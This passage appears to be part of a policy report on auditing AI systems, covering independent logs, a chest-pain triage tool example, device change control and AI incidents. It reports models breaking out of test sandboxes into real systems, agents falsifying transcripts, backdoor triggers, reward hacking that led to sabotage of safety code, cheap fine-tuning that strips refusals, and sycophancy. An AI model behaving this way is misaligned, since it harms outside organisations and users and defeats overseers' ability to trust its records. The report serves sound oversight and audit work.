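Financial auditors have long treated these as separate questions. They ask whether each recorded event happened (occurrence) and whether the records include every event (completeness). Zhao applies the distinction to AI agents and argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it fixes four things:

- the policy that the agent or company is supposed to have followed, with its version
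- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, who writes each one, and whether an auditor can obtain them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "our agent is safe" is too vague to check against logs. Zhao gives the example of a firm that claims "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The narrower, checkable version is that for every email with an attachment sent outside the firm in March, a person had already granted a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that every outgoing email has to pass through keep the records.

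One email went to a press address after someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the permission server had no matching entry. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the claim. In another variation, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four. The agent or a person using the same account might have sent the fourth, so the verdict on that email must wait until another record identifies the sender.

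For the same reason, a company's own log can never fully support its claim. Say the log for the chest-pain tool shows one test run in March, with a clean result. The company may have run the test only once, or it may have run it ten times and logged only the clean run. The log is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who reads nothing else must give both the same verdict. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the company ran the test ten times, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it ran the test once. Signatures and checkpoints don't change this, because they would be identical too.

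To support the company's report, a regulator therefore needs a record that the company doesn't write and that would have shown the other nine runs. One confirmed run missing from the report is enough to contradict it.

Zhao proves these results for a simplified case in which the company may leave actions out of its log but never invents any, and the independent writer is always accurate. The email case is hypothetical, and nobody has yet measured how well auditors would do with the method. The central point still holds, because if a real company also invents entries, its own log becomes even weaker evidence.

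### An experiment with false logs

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain reveals false entries made by the program that writes the log. They used aider, a programming agent whose harness also records each run. They added a hash chain to this record and then made the harness falsify it. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had calculated correct hashes of the false text.

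The researchers also kept a second log, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. Every message between the harness and the model had to pass through a program that copied it to the ledger. The ledger also recorded each process the harness started and each file that changed. The researchers compared the ledger with the record to find omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and inventions, which appeared only in the record. The comparison exposed all 28 false records.

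That was an easy test, because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder one, they set the comparison rules before any runs and used a model from a different company. They then copied the records and made one change in each copy. The comparison detected 64 of the 66 altered copies, and none of the 84 unaltered records triggered a false alarm for invented text. By the arithmetic for clean runs, the true rate of such false alarms could still be as high as about 3.5%, or higher if similar runs tend to succeed and fail together.

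Careful reading was a poor substitute. These figures are from an earlier set of 115 records and their altered copies.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Three people, by majority | 37% | 10% |

The ledger also revealed a problem that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts one command at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but did not save the reply or the rejection. In the runs with the third company's model, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records had gaps from this fault or a similar one. Those 19 records looked orderly and complete, so a developer could give such logs to a regulator in good faith.

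A second log has weaknesses too. If the harness sends the model a false report that a failed test passed, the ledger copies the false report. In 11 runs with such a report, only the ledger's record of processes revealed the error, because it showed that the test had ended in failure. Whoever runs the ledger could also rewrite it. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger.

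The experiment covered five programming agents on 14 tasks of at most seven minutes, so it does not give detection rates for medical conversations. The chest-pain tool should be easier to check in one respect, because most of its test consists of a message and a reply that both pass through the supplier's servers. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

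### Making "we reported every run" checkable

The maker of the chest-pain tool might write in its test report, "We reported every run of this evaluation." Zhao's four elements let a reviewer check this claim.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Reporting rule 1.0: the report lists every run, with its score or the reason it stopped. A run begins when the tool receives the first message |
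| Actions and period | All use of message set 6, whole or in part, on any version of the tool, 2 to 20 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | Test report and test log (the maker); job log (the cloud company's scheduler); request log (the model supplier) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if the outside logs establish one run that the report omits. Supported if those logs are complete and every run in them is in the report. Otherwise undecidable |

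Without the words "whole or in part", the company could send 290 of the 300 messages and leave the run out of its report by calling it a rehearsal. It could also test ten sets of instructions and report only the runs from the set that performed best if the wording didn't cover "any version".

A computing cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns work to its machines, records when each job started and stopped, which account submitted it and which machines it used. The test engineers do not write those entries, but a job name such as "test3" doesn't show what was run. The model supplier's log is more informative. If the report lists one run of 300 messages and the supplier counted 3,000 requests from the maker's account that week, the other 2,700 need explaining. They might be harmless retries or requests made while writing the instructions. The supplier could narrow this down by hashing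 each incoming patient message and comparing it with the hashes of the 300 test messages, without giving the reviewer any text.

Other organisations could keep a second log of the testing. If a hospital owned the test messages and released them only through its own server, the server would log every use. When a model grades the replies, the model's provider has a record of how many it graded.

A developer that tests its own foundation model on its own machines will find it harder to choose a second writer for the log, because its staff also run the scheduler. Under Zhao's method, a log from a separate team beyond the testers' control would be enough. A regulator might reasonably want a more independent record, such as a copy of the scheduler's log sent to an outside body in real time.

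Even good logs kept by an outside party can't rule out a run on a different account or a laptop, or one with slightly reworded messages. The claim should therefore list the accounts and machines it covers, so that a reviewer knows which places nobody checked.

### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of stored transcripts from 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic carried out the review in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. In three incidents, Claude models that were supposed to work in a sealed simulation got into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

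The transcripts were good evidence of what the models did. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, though the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. The company acknowledged it would have found the problem sooner if someone had monitored the logs as the tests ran, or if it and its testing partner had reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A network log is a second writer in Zhao's sense, because it records internet connections regardless of what the model or test software writes.

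The search was less reliable as evidence of how many incidents had occurred. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, going far beyond its cybersecurity tests. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Its count is much stronger evidence than the first, but it still depends on the transcripts being complete and on the software recognising signs of internet access.

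Transcripts were weakest as evidence of what a model believed. In July Anthropic reported that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation, as they often wrote in their reasoning. In September it withdrew that conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 and acknowledged that it should not have inferred a belief so confidently from the model's words.

The stored transcripts made this correction possible. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system, whereas during the incident the model had clearly done so in its reasoning for about 1%. The researchers also edited the transcript to make the environment look more real and let the model continue from there. It acknowledged more often that the systems might be real but behaved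 much the same, and mostly stopped only when told unambiguously that the systems were real. Anthropic still treats its conclusions about the model's inner state as uncertain.

The chest-pain tool's logs have the same limit. If the tool tells a patient to rest and its reasoning mentions indigestion, the log shows only that the tool wrote the word. The engineers would have to change the patient's message and run the tool again to learn whether indigestion was the reason for the advice.

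An AI agent may also interfere with the log. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the OpenAI incident, found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Device record rules assume that the product under test can't edit its own test record, so an AI agent's log needs to be stored somewhere the agent can't reach.

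### The European logging rule

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July. According to Zhao, it now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. The chest-pain tool might meet both descriptions, since the list includes systems that triage emergency patients and the safety laws cover medical devices.

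Article 12 covers the system in use, so it wouldn't by itself produce a record of the ten test runs. The Act separately requires technical documentation to include test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Neither provision requires a log from a second writer.

Providers must keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August, so a company that kept comparable records for only six months could have deleted the evidence by then.

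Two standards on logging were close to completion in autumn 2026. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached the final-draft stage in August, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval at the end of September. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law.

Bisconti and Galisai suggest that such standards could require synchronised clocks, verified identities, detection of tampering, and fixed fields for inputs, outputs, the model's version and any action it takes through a tool. With those fields, an investigator could reconstruct a bad reply from the chest-pain tool. The log could still be incomplete, so Zhao wants standards to require a named second writer for every important kind of action and routine comparison of the two logs.

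### Privacy, secrecy and the cost of reading

Tests with invented patients don't raise privacy problems, but the best tests of the chest-pain tool would use real messages. An append-only log of those would permanently store people's symptoms, and a patient may have a legal right to have them deleted. The maker can keep the messages in a separate store and put only their hashes in the chain, so that deleting a message leaves the chain intact. Short messages need an extra precaution, because anyone could hash "my chest hurts" and look for a match. The maker can prevent this by adding a random string to each message before hashing, keeping the string secret and deleting it with the message. The supplier then can't match messages by their hashes, so for real patients the maker would have to choose between adding the strings and allowing the supplier to match. Zhao recommends that a second writer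 keep only the fields that the verdict requires. To count runs, the supplier needs times, accounts and perhaps hashes, but not symptoms.

Developers have their own reasons to keep logs secret. Anthropic published one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations whose systems its models had entered. OpenAI gave METR's investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but limited how many verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning they could publish. The investigators' report states that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. Public readers have to trust this statement, but a regulator with a right to inspect the logs could check it.

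Storage costs little by comparison. In the Hearsay experiment, the second log needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but it grew to 2.78 times their size because two of the programs kept rewriting their files. The chest-pain tool's 300 messages and replies would fit in about a megabyte.

Reading the logs is the main expense of an audit. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's software flagged would need about 77 working years. Anthropic used Claude instead and could not check all its judgements by hand. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also had to reconstruct some of the times, and their data was missing a small part of the activity.

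Comparing two logs takes people much less time because ordinary software can do most of it. A regulator could match every job in the scheduler's log against the test report in seconds, then have people read only the runs that don't match and a random sample of those that do.

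## Records of change

A test report and its logs describe one version of the chest-pain tool, and the maker will probably change it soon after patients begin to use it. Change control is the procedure a company uses to describe, assess, test, approve and record a change before releasing it. A regulator reads these records to judge how much of the old evidence still applies to the new version.

### From a request to a release

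ISO 13485 requires a device manufacturer to judge how much a design change matters for function, performance, usability and safety, and then to review, test and approve the change before it takes effect. Under IEC 62304, engineers may change a controlled item only in response to an approved change request, and the company must be able to trace the change to that request and to any problem report that prompted it. These two change records are invented, and italics again mark entries that the tool's maker cannot fill in with confidence.

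| Entry | Infusion pump | Chest-pain tool |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A hospital needs limits for a 61st drug | Patients complain that the tool repeats its warnings |
| Description | One new line in the file of drug limits | One new instruction: do not repeat advice the patient has acknowledged |
| Effect on risks | H1, too much drug; no other hazard involves this file | C3, lost warning; *effect on the other rows unknown* |
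| Tests to repeat | T1 for the new drug; a check that the other 60 limits are the same | The 40 scripted conversations; *perhaps everything else* |
| Approval | Chief engineer and a clinician, 4 May | Chief engineer and a clinician, 4 May |
| New version | Limits file 2.1 | Instructions 18 |
| New review by the regulator | No; reason on file | *Depends on the effect on risks* |

The third row is the impact analysis. Engineers work out which parts of the product a change can affect, look up the hazards linked to those parts in the trace matrix, and repeat the tests listed for those hazards. The pump's engineers can skip the air-bubble test because the code that reads the bubble detector never opens the file of drug limits.

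The last row matters most to the regulator. Many US medical devices reach the market through a 510(k), an application showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes exempts a change that only strengthens cybersecurity or only restores the device to its cleared specification. For other changes, the manufacturer considers whether the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm, alters a control for such a risk, or significantly affects clinical performance. The manufacturer itself decides whether a new 510(k) is needed and, if it decides against applying, keeps its reasons on file for inspectors.

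### Approval for changes planned in advance

A company that retrains the AI model in a medical device every few months could need a new FDA application each time. In December 2022 Congress gave FDA the power to approve such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance for devices with AI, recommends three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the version this guidance replaced, explains that a plan is for changes that would otherwise need a new application. Manufacturers document smaller changes in their quality system.

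According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the modifications must be specific, limited and verifiable, and must stay within the device's intended use. The protocol covers data, retraining, acceptance criteria, release and the conditions for going back to the earlier version. The impact assessment covers each change alone and all of them together.

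Suppose the chest-pain tool has an emergency detector, a small separate model that its maker trains. When the detector recognises an emergency, ordinary software forces the tool to recommend an ambulance. The detector also raises a false alarm in 12% of conversations with patients who have no emergency, and the maker wants to bring that down. Its plan might read:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
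| Planned modifications | Retrain the detector on new patient messages up to four times a year to reduce false alarms; same patients, same inputs, same three recommendations |
| Protocol: data | Messages from three hospitals, labelled by cardiologists; a fresh test set for each update, which the training team never sees |
| Protocol: pass limit | At most one miss in 473 heart-attack messages; false alarms in fewer than 12% of non-emergency conversations; no patient group loses more than two points of accuracy |
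| Protocol: rollback | Restore the previous version within an hour if the share of a week's conversations that end in ambulance advice is more than 1.5 points below the expected share, or if a clinician confirms a missed heart attack that the previous version would have caught |
| Impact assessment | Fewer needless ambulances, but the detector may learn to ignore unusual descriptions; compare each update with the original version as well as the last one |

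Allowing one miss in 473 again supports a 1% limit on the miss rate. Each update is compared with the original version because four updates could each pass while lowering performance for older women by two points, for a total loss of eight points.

The first update misses one heart attack and cuts false alarms to 9%. It passes, so the maker releases it without a new application, records the results and tells users what changed. About 1% of conversations involve a real emergency, so the maker expects ambulance advice in about 10% of conversations, which puts the rollback limit at 8.5%. In the third week, 8.1% of conversations include ambulance advice. With 5,000 conversations a week, the rate would fall below 8.5% by chance only about once in 5,000 weeks, so the maker restores the old detector and investigates. If the second update misses three heart attacks, the maker can't release it under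 the plan.

A version that also recognised strokes would need a new application however well it performed. FDA's own scenarios set similar limits. According to Brown and Szewczyk, a company could plan to retrain a patient monitor to reduce false alarms, but not to add a new prediction. It could plan to extend a tool that examines skin lesions to more smartphones with adequate cameras, but not to change the tool's users from clinicians to patients. A company that departs from its authorised plan may be selling an adulterated or misbranded device, which is illegal.

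The plan works for the detector because the maker can state in advance what will change and what must stay the same. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a set of slides on generative AI devices for mental health, lists questions that FDA still had about such plans for generative AI, including how specific the modifications can be, given the nature of the technology, and what limits a plan would need on automatic updates. Updates to a foundation model commonly aim to make it more helpful, which no reviewer could verify as a specific change.

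### How foundation models change

The chest-pain tool's maker, or the company that supplies its model, might make any of these changes:

- Further training changes the weights. Developers do it to add knowledge, correct bad answers or adjust the model's manner.
- New instructions leave the weights alone but affect every conversation.
- New tools let the model do more. A tool for looking up the nearest hospital could also return the wrong hospital.
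- Altered safeguards change which replies reach the patient. A filter with a lower threshold blocks more bad advice and more good advice.
- Compressed (quantized) weights make the model cheaper to run.

Compression can change a model's behaviour, although it seems the most harmless of these changes because nobody intends that effect. In 2024 Abhinav Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft compared compressed models with the originals on standard question sets. Overall accuracy was often almost the same, but some answers had changed from right to wrong, and a similar number from wrong to right. A maker that compared only the total scores would miss these changes. In the same year, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that someone could deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision but writes insecure code once a user compresses it.

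### Why effects don't stay near the change

Further training is the hardest case for impact analysis. In simplified form, let f(x) be the score a model gives to a particular reply to message x. One small step of training on an example e adjusts the weights to reduce L(e), the model's error on that example. The score for x then moves by about:

Δf(x) ≈ −η ∇f(x) · ∇L(e)

Here η is the size of the step. Each ∇ lists how strongly each weight affects the quantity beside it, and the dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding the results. If no weight mattered to both quantities, the sum would be zero and training on e would not affect x. The pump's screen dimmer and drug limits are nearly this separate, and an engineer can confirm it by reading the code. In a language model, both lists cover the same billions of weights, so training on an example about insurance forms can shift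 the score for telling a patient to rest. Engineers have to run the model to find out by how much.

Most of these shifts are tiny, since otherwise developers could never improve one ability without ruining others. But a small amount of training can sometimes have a large effect. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's tendency to refuse harmful requests by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Training on ordinary data with no harmful content also weakened the refusals, though by less.

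### Narrow training with broad effects

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, a well-known experiment on side effects of training. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. As one would expect, the trained model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of similar tasks.

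The researchers then asked the trained model questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used a second model to grade each answer for coherence and alignment with human values. On eight selected questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The model sometimes suggested a large dose of sleeping pills to a user who complained of boredom. On a broader set of questions the researchers had chosen beforehand, the rate of misaligned answers was about 6%.

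Two comparison models help explain the result. One was trained on secure code and showed no such effect. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a computer security class, and it also stayed well behaved. The original model had apparently learned something from the assistant deceiving the user, not just from the code. An engineer filling in a change record would have described both sets of insecure code the same way.

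In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so someone retesting the model without knowing the trigger would almost certainly have found nothing.

In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, which is small by current standards. The same month, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside the model that they linked to a "toxic persona". They could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or suppressing that pattern, and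 training on a few hundred good examples restored normal answers. The version of the original study that *Nature* published in January 2026 included a misalignment rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

In these experiments, researchers chose training data that a careful developer would reject. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used conditions closer to ordinary development. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials. Standard safety training on conversations then made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent. A company that repeated only its conversational tests after that training would have recorded the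 problem as solved.

Nobody knows how often routine updates have side effects on this scale, but the subject of the training data is still a poor guide to which tests to repeat after an update. If the chest-pain tool's maker trains its model on 6,000 answers about insurance, it also needs to repeat the heart-attack messages, along with some questions unrelated to either subject.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

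In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes in unusual detail how the company made the decision. The update combined several changes, including better use of customers' feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward in training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

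OpenAI then tested the combined model before release. Its scores on the company's standard question sets generally looked good, including those on behaviour, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and none of the expert testers explicitly flagged it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

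OpenAI's test results were good, but a few experts were uneasy about the model. OpenAI released it because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to overrule the experts on the basis of automated tests and user trials.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior, and that night it edited the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours and was possible only because OpenAI had kept a known good version.

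Device change control would have helped with part of this. FDA asks for an impact assessment of changes in combination, which OpenAI could not have provided from its separate tests. A written rollback rule might have led to a rollback a day earlier. But a device reviewer would still have seen passing results throughout the file, because the matrix had no row for sycophancy and so OpenAI did not test for it. The only warning was the experts' opinion, which is a good reason to record dissent beside the scores. The chest-pain tool has the same weakness in row C3, because patients who want to hear that their pain is only indigestion may well give a thumbs-up to a tool that agrees.

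Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, block a release even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It planned an extra trial stage with volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

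### Unapproved edits to Grok's instructions

OpenAI's managers knew what they were approving, but Elon Musk's company xAI blamed an unauthorised change for its chatbot's behaviour in May 2025. The chatbot, Grok, had begun to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on the social network X. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that somebody changed Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI did not disclose who. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

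It was the second such incident. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

An approval procedure that staff can bypass leaves a misleading record. xAI's approved changes for 14 May, for example, would not have shown the unapproved change made that day. The software itself has to enforce the procedure by loading only instructions with a recorded approval. A regulator could then check compliance by comparing the fingerprint of the running instructions with the last approved entry.

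xAI promised stronger checks on edits and a team to watch for incidents around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It also began to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and its history. That gives outsiders a dated list of changes, though they have to trust that the published text is the one in use.

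Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of a different kind of failure in July, when an update to another part of the system accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic messages, and the update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI did not describe this change as unauthorised. A rule about edits to the instructions would not have caught it, because the engineers had changed code elsewhere. A test of the assembled system might have caught it, and an automatic comparison of the full instructions before and after the update would have.

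### What developers now do when a model changes

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the features that developers' safety policies share, with tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

The EU's code of practice contains the most specific duty to update a safety record. A developer that has signed the code's safety chapter must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer or a serious incident can all provide those grounds. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions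 such as when a model has not changed.

This is close to the device rule and has the same main weakness. The developer decides whether a change has undermined its own argument, and must do so before running the tests needed to find out. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model but sets no numerical threshold for that term.

OpenAI added a different kind of checkpoint in 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the reviews between these stages. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

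In the research stage, OpenAI keeps the model isolated from the internet. Before staff can use it for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to bypass security limits and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour. It also replays records of earlier programming work to see how the new model would act. It runs these tests before staff use because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, reviews the alerts from the period of staff use and publishes a system card. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

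Device makers also hold design reviews at planned stages, but their rules pay little attention to harm from a prototype in the company's own offices, and OpenAI's scheme is stronger on that risk. It is less clear what the stages add for a model that has reached the public, which is where the GPT-4o update went wrong. OpenAI also wants safety documentation earlier, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

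### When to test again

For the chest-pain tool, a workable set of rules might be:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any further training, or a different foundation model | Full: every row of the matrix, red teaming and questions on unrelated subjects |
| New instructions or tools | Partial: all automated tests, and red teaming of whatever the change was meant to affect |
| Altered safeguard | Partial: missed emergencies and false alarms, with the new threshold |
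| Compressed weights or different chips | Partial: compare replies message by message; full if more than 1% of the recommendations differ |
| New colours on the login page | None, if the record shows that the model's inputs and outputs are the same |
| Six months without a change | Partial: a new sample of patients' messages |

An outsider can enforce fixed triggers like these. If the weights changed on 3 June and the next full test ran in September, an inspector can identify a breach without judging whether the change was important. The company also can't avoid a test by calling a change minor when a deadline is close.

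It is hard to choose which changes to count. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy, since revised, called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power, or had accumulated six months' worth of further training and similar improvements. Those thresholds were sensible for detecting new abilities, which tend to grow with scale, but training on 6,000 examples of insecure code would fall far below them. Companies can also split a large change into smaller ones that each stay below a threshold.

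With continuous retesting, the maker does not have to guess which changes matter. If it sends the same messages to the live tool every night, it may notice an unapproved edit, the return of an old set of instructions or an update that a supplier forgot to mention. Such tests can find known failures with few messages. If a training run had made 6% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned, 100 independent answers would include at least one misaligned answer 99.8% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be only about 10%.

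Frequent tests also produce false alarms. Suppose the maker tests weekly and raises an alarm whenever a result is bad enough to occur by chance 5% of the time. Over a year, the probability of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

Staff who investigate one false alarm after another will start to ignore them. A stricter limit of 0.1% lowers the probability of a false alarm to about 5%, but the maker needs more messages to catch the same decline. If engineers see the results each week, they may also adjust the tool until it does well on those messages. Continuous testing also covers only what somebody has turned into an automated test, so a nightly run of OpenAI's tests in April 2025 would have passed every night.

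Research offers little guidance on the right interval. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped, only 14 dealt mainly with whether evidence about an AI agent stays valid over time, the fewest of any of their five subjects. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes an approach that combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditors who deliberately look for failures.

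A similar combination would suit the chest-pain tool. Automated tests cost little, so the maker can run them every night and after every change. Red teaming and patient studies take weeks, so they need set triggers, which should include any unexplained movement in the nightly results. The maker should also record each decision to skip a test, with a name, a date and a reason, as device companies do when they decide that a change needs no new application. If a change later harms a patient, investigators can see whether anyone considered that change.

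## When the device maker does not control the model

Change control works best when the company that sells a product also controls changes to it. But the chest-pain tool's maker rents its model from a supplier, which can retrain the model, alter its safeguards or withdraw it without asking the maker or the FDA.

### How IEC 62304 treats bought software

Device makers have used other companies' software for decades. IEC 62304 calls it software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not written for medical devices, and older software without adequate development records. An infusion pump's operating system is a typical example.

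The standard allows SOUP but requires the maker to identify the component by name, supplier and version, and to state what the device needs from it and what hardware and software it needs to run. If a failure of the component could contribute to a hazardous situation, the maker must assess the effect and read any list of known faults that the supplier publishes for that version. The maker also needs a procedure for handling updates, fixes and the end of support.

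In this invented example, italics mark the entries that the tool's maker cannot complete with confidence.

| Entry | Pump's operating system | Chest-pain tool's foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, supplier, version 7.2 | Name, supplier, release date; *exact weights unknown* |
| What the device needs from it | Read the flow sensor every 10 milliseconds | *Recognise a heart attack in a patient's own words* |
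| What it needs to run | A listed processor and 64 megabytes of memory | *The supplier chooses the chips and serving software* |
| Known faults | 212 published; three affect timing, none in the way this pump uses it | *General weaknesses in the system card; no list of faults* |
| Effect of failure | Pumping stops and a separate alarm sounds | A patient having a heart attack rests at home |
| Updates | The maker installs them when it is ready | *The supplier decides; notice depends on the contract* |
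| Training data | Not applicable | *A few general paragraphs* |

The maker can complete the row on the effect of failure because it knows what its product does with a bad answer. The row on known faults is much harder to complete because a warning that a model "may give inaccurate medical information" is too general to check against a product. An operating system's fault list, by contrast, might include a clock that stops after 49 days without a restart, and the pump's engineers can check whether any pump runs that long.

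IEC 62304 has no entry for training data, but the maker needs to know what the model was trained on to interpret its own tests. Suppose the tool missed two of 500 test messages, but 300 of the messages came from public websites and the supplier had trained the model on them, answers included. If both misses were among the 200 new messages, the tool's miss rate on new messages would be 1%, not 0.4%. Innolitics reports that FDA's August discussion paper lists this problem, called contamination, among the weaknesses of public benchmarks.

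FDA's separate guidance on off-the-shelf software recommends that the device maker audit the supplier's development methods if the product could cause serious harm. FDA warns that the software may not be appropriate for the device if the maker can't do this and the risk remains high after other controls. A small device maker is unlikely to get permission to audit a leading AI developer.

### "A special kind of SOUP"

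St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues at Dundalk Institute of Technology in Ireland and the device company Brainlab think the existing rules for SOUP (software of unknown provenance) are not enough for AI. Their paper, *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development*, calls pre-trained models "a special kind of SOUP". Current standards require no more control over such a model than over a programming interface or a development tool, even though the model can bring in bias, private data or deliberately planted behaviour from its training. The researchers found no project under way at the international or European standards bodies to cover pre-trained models in healthcare. China's device regulator issued a standard for them, YY/T 1833.5, in 2024.

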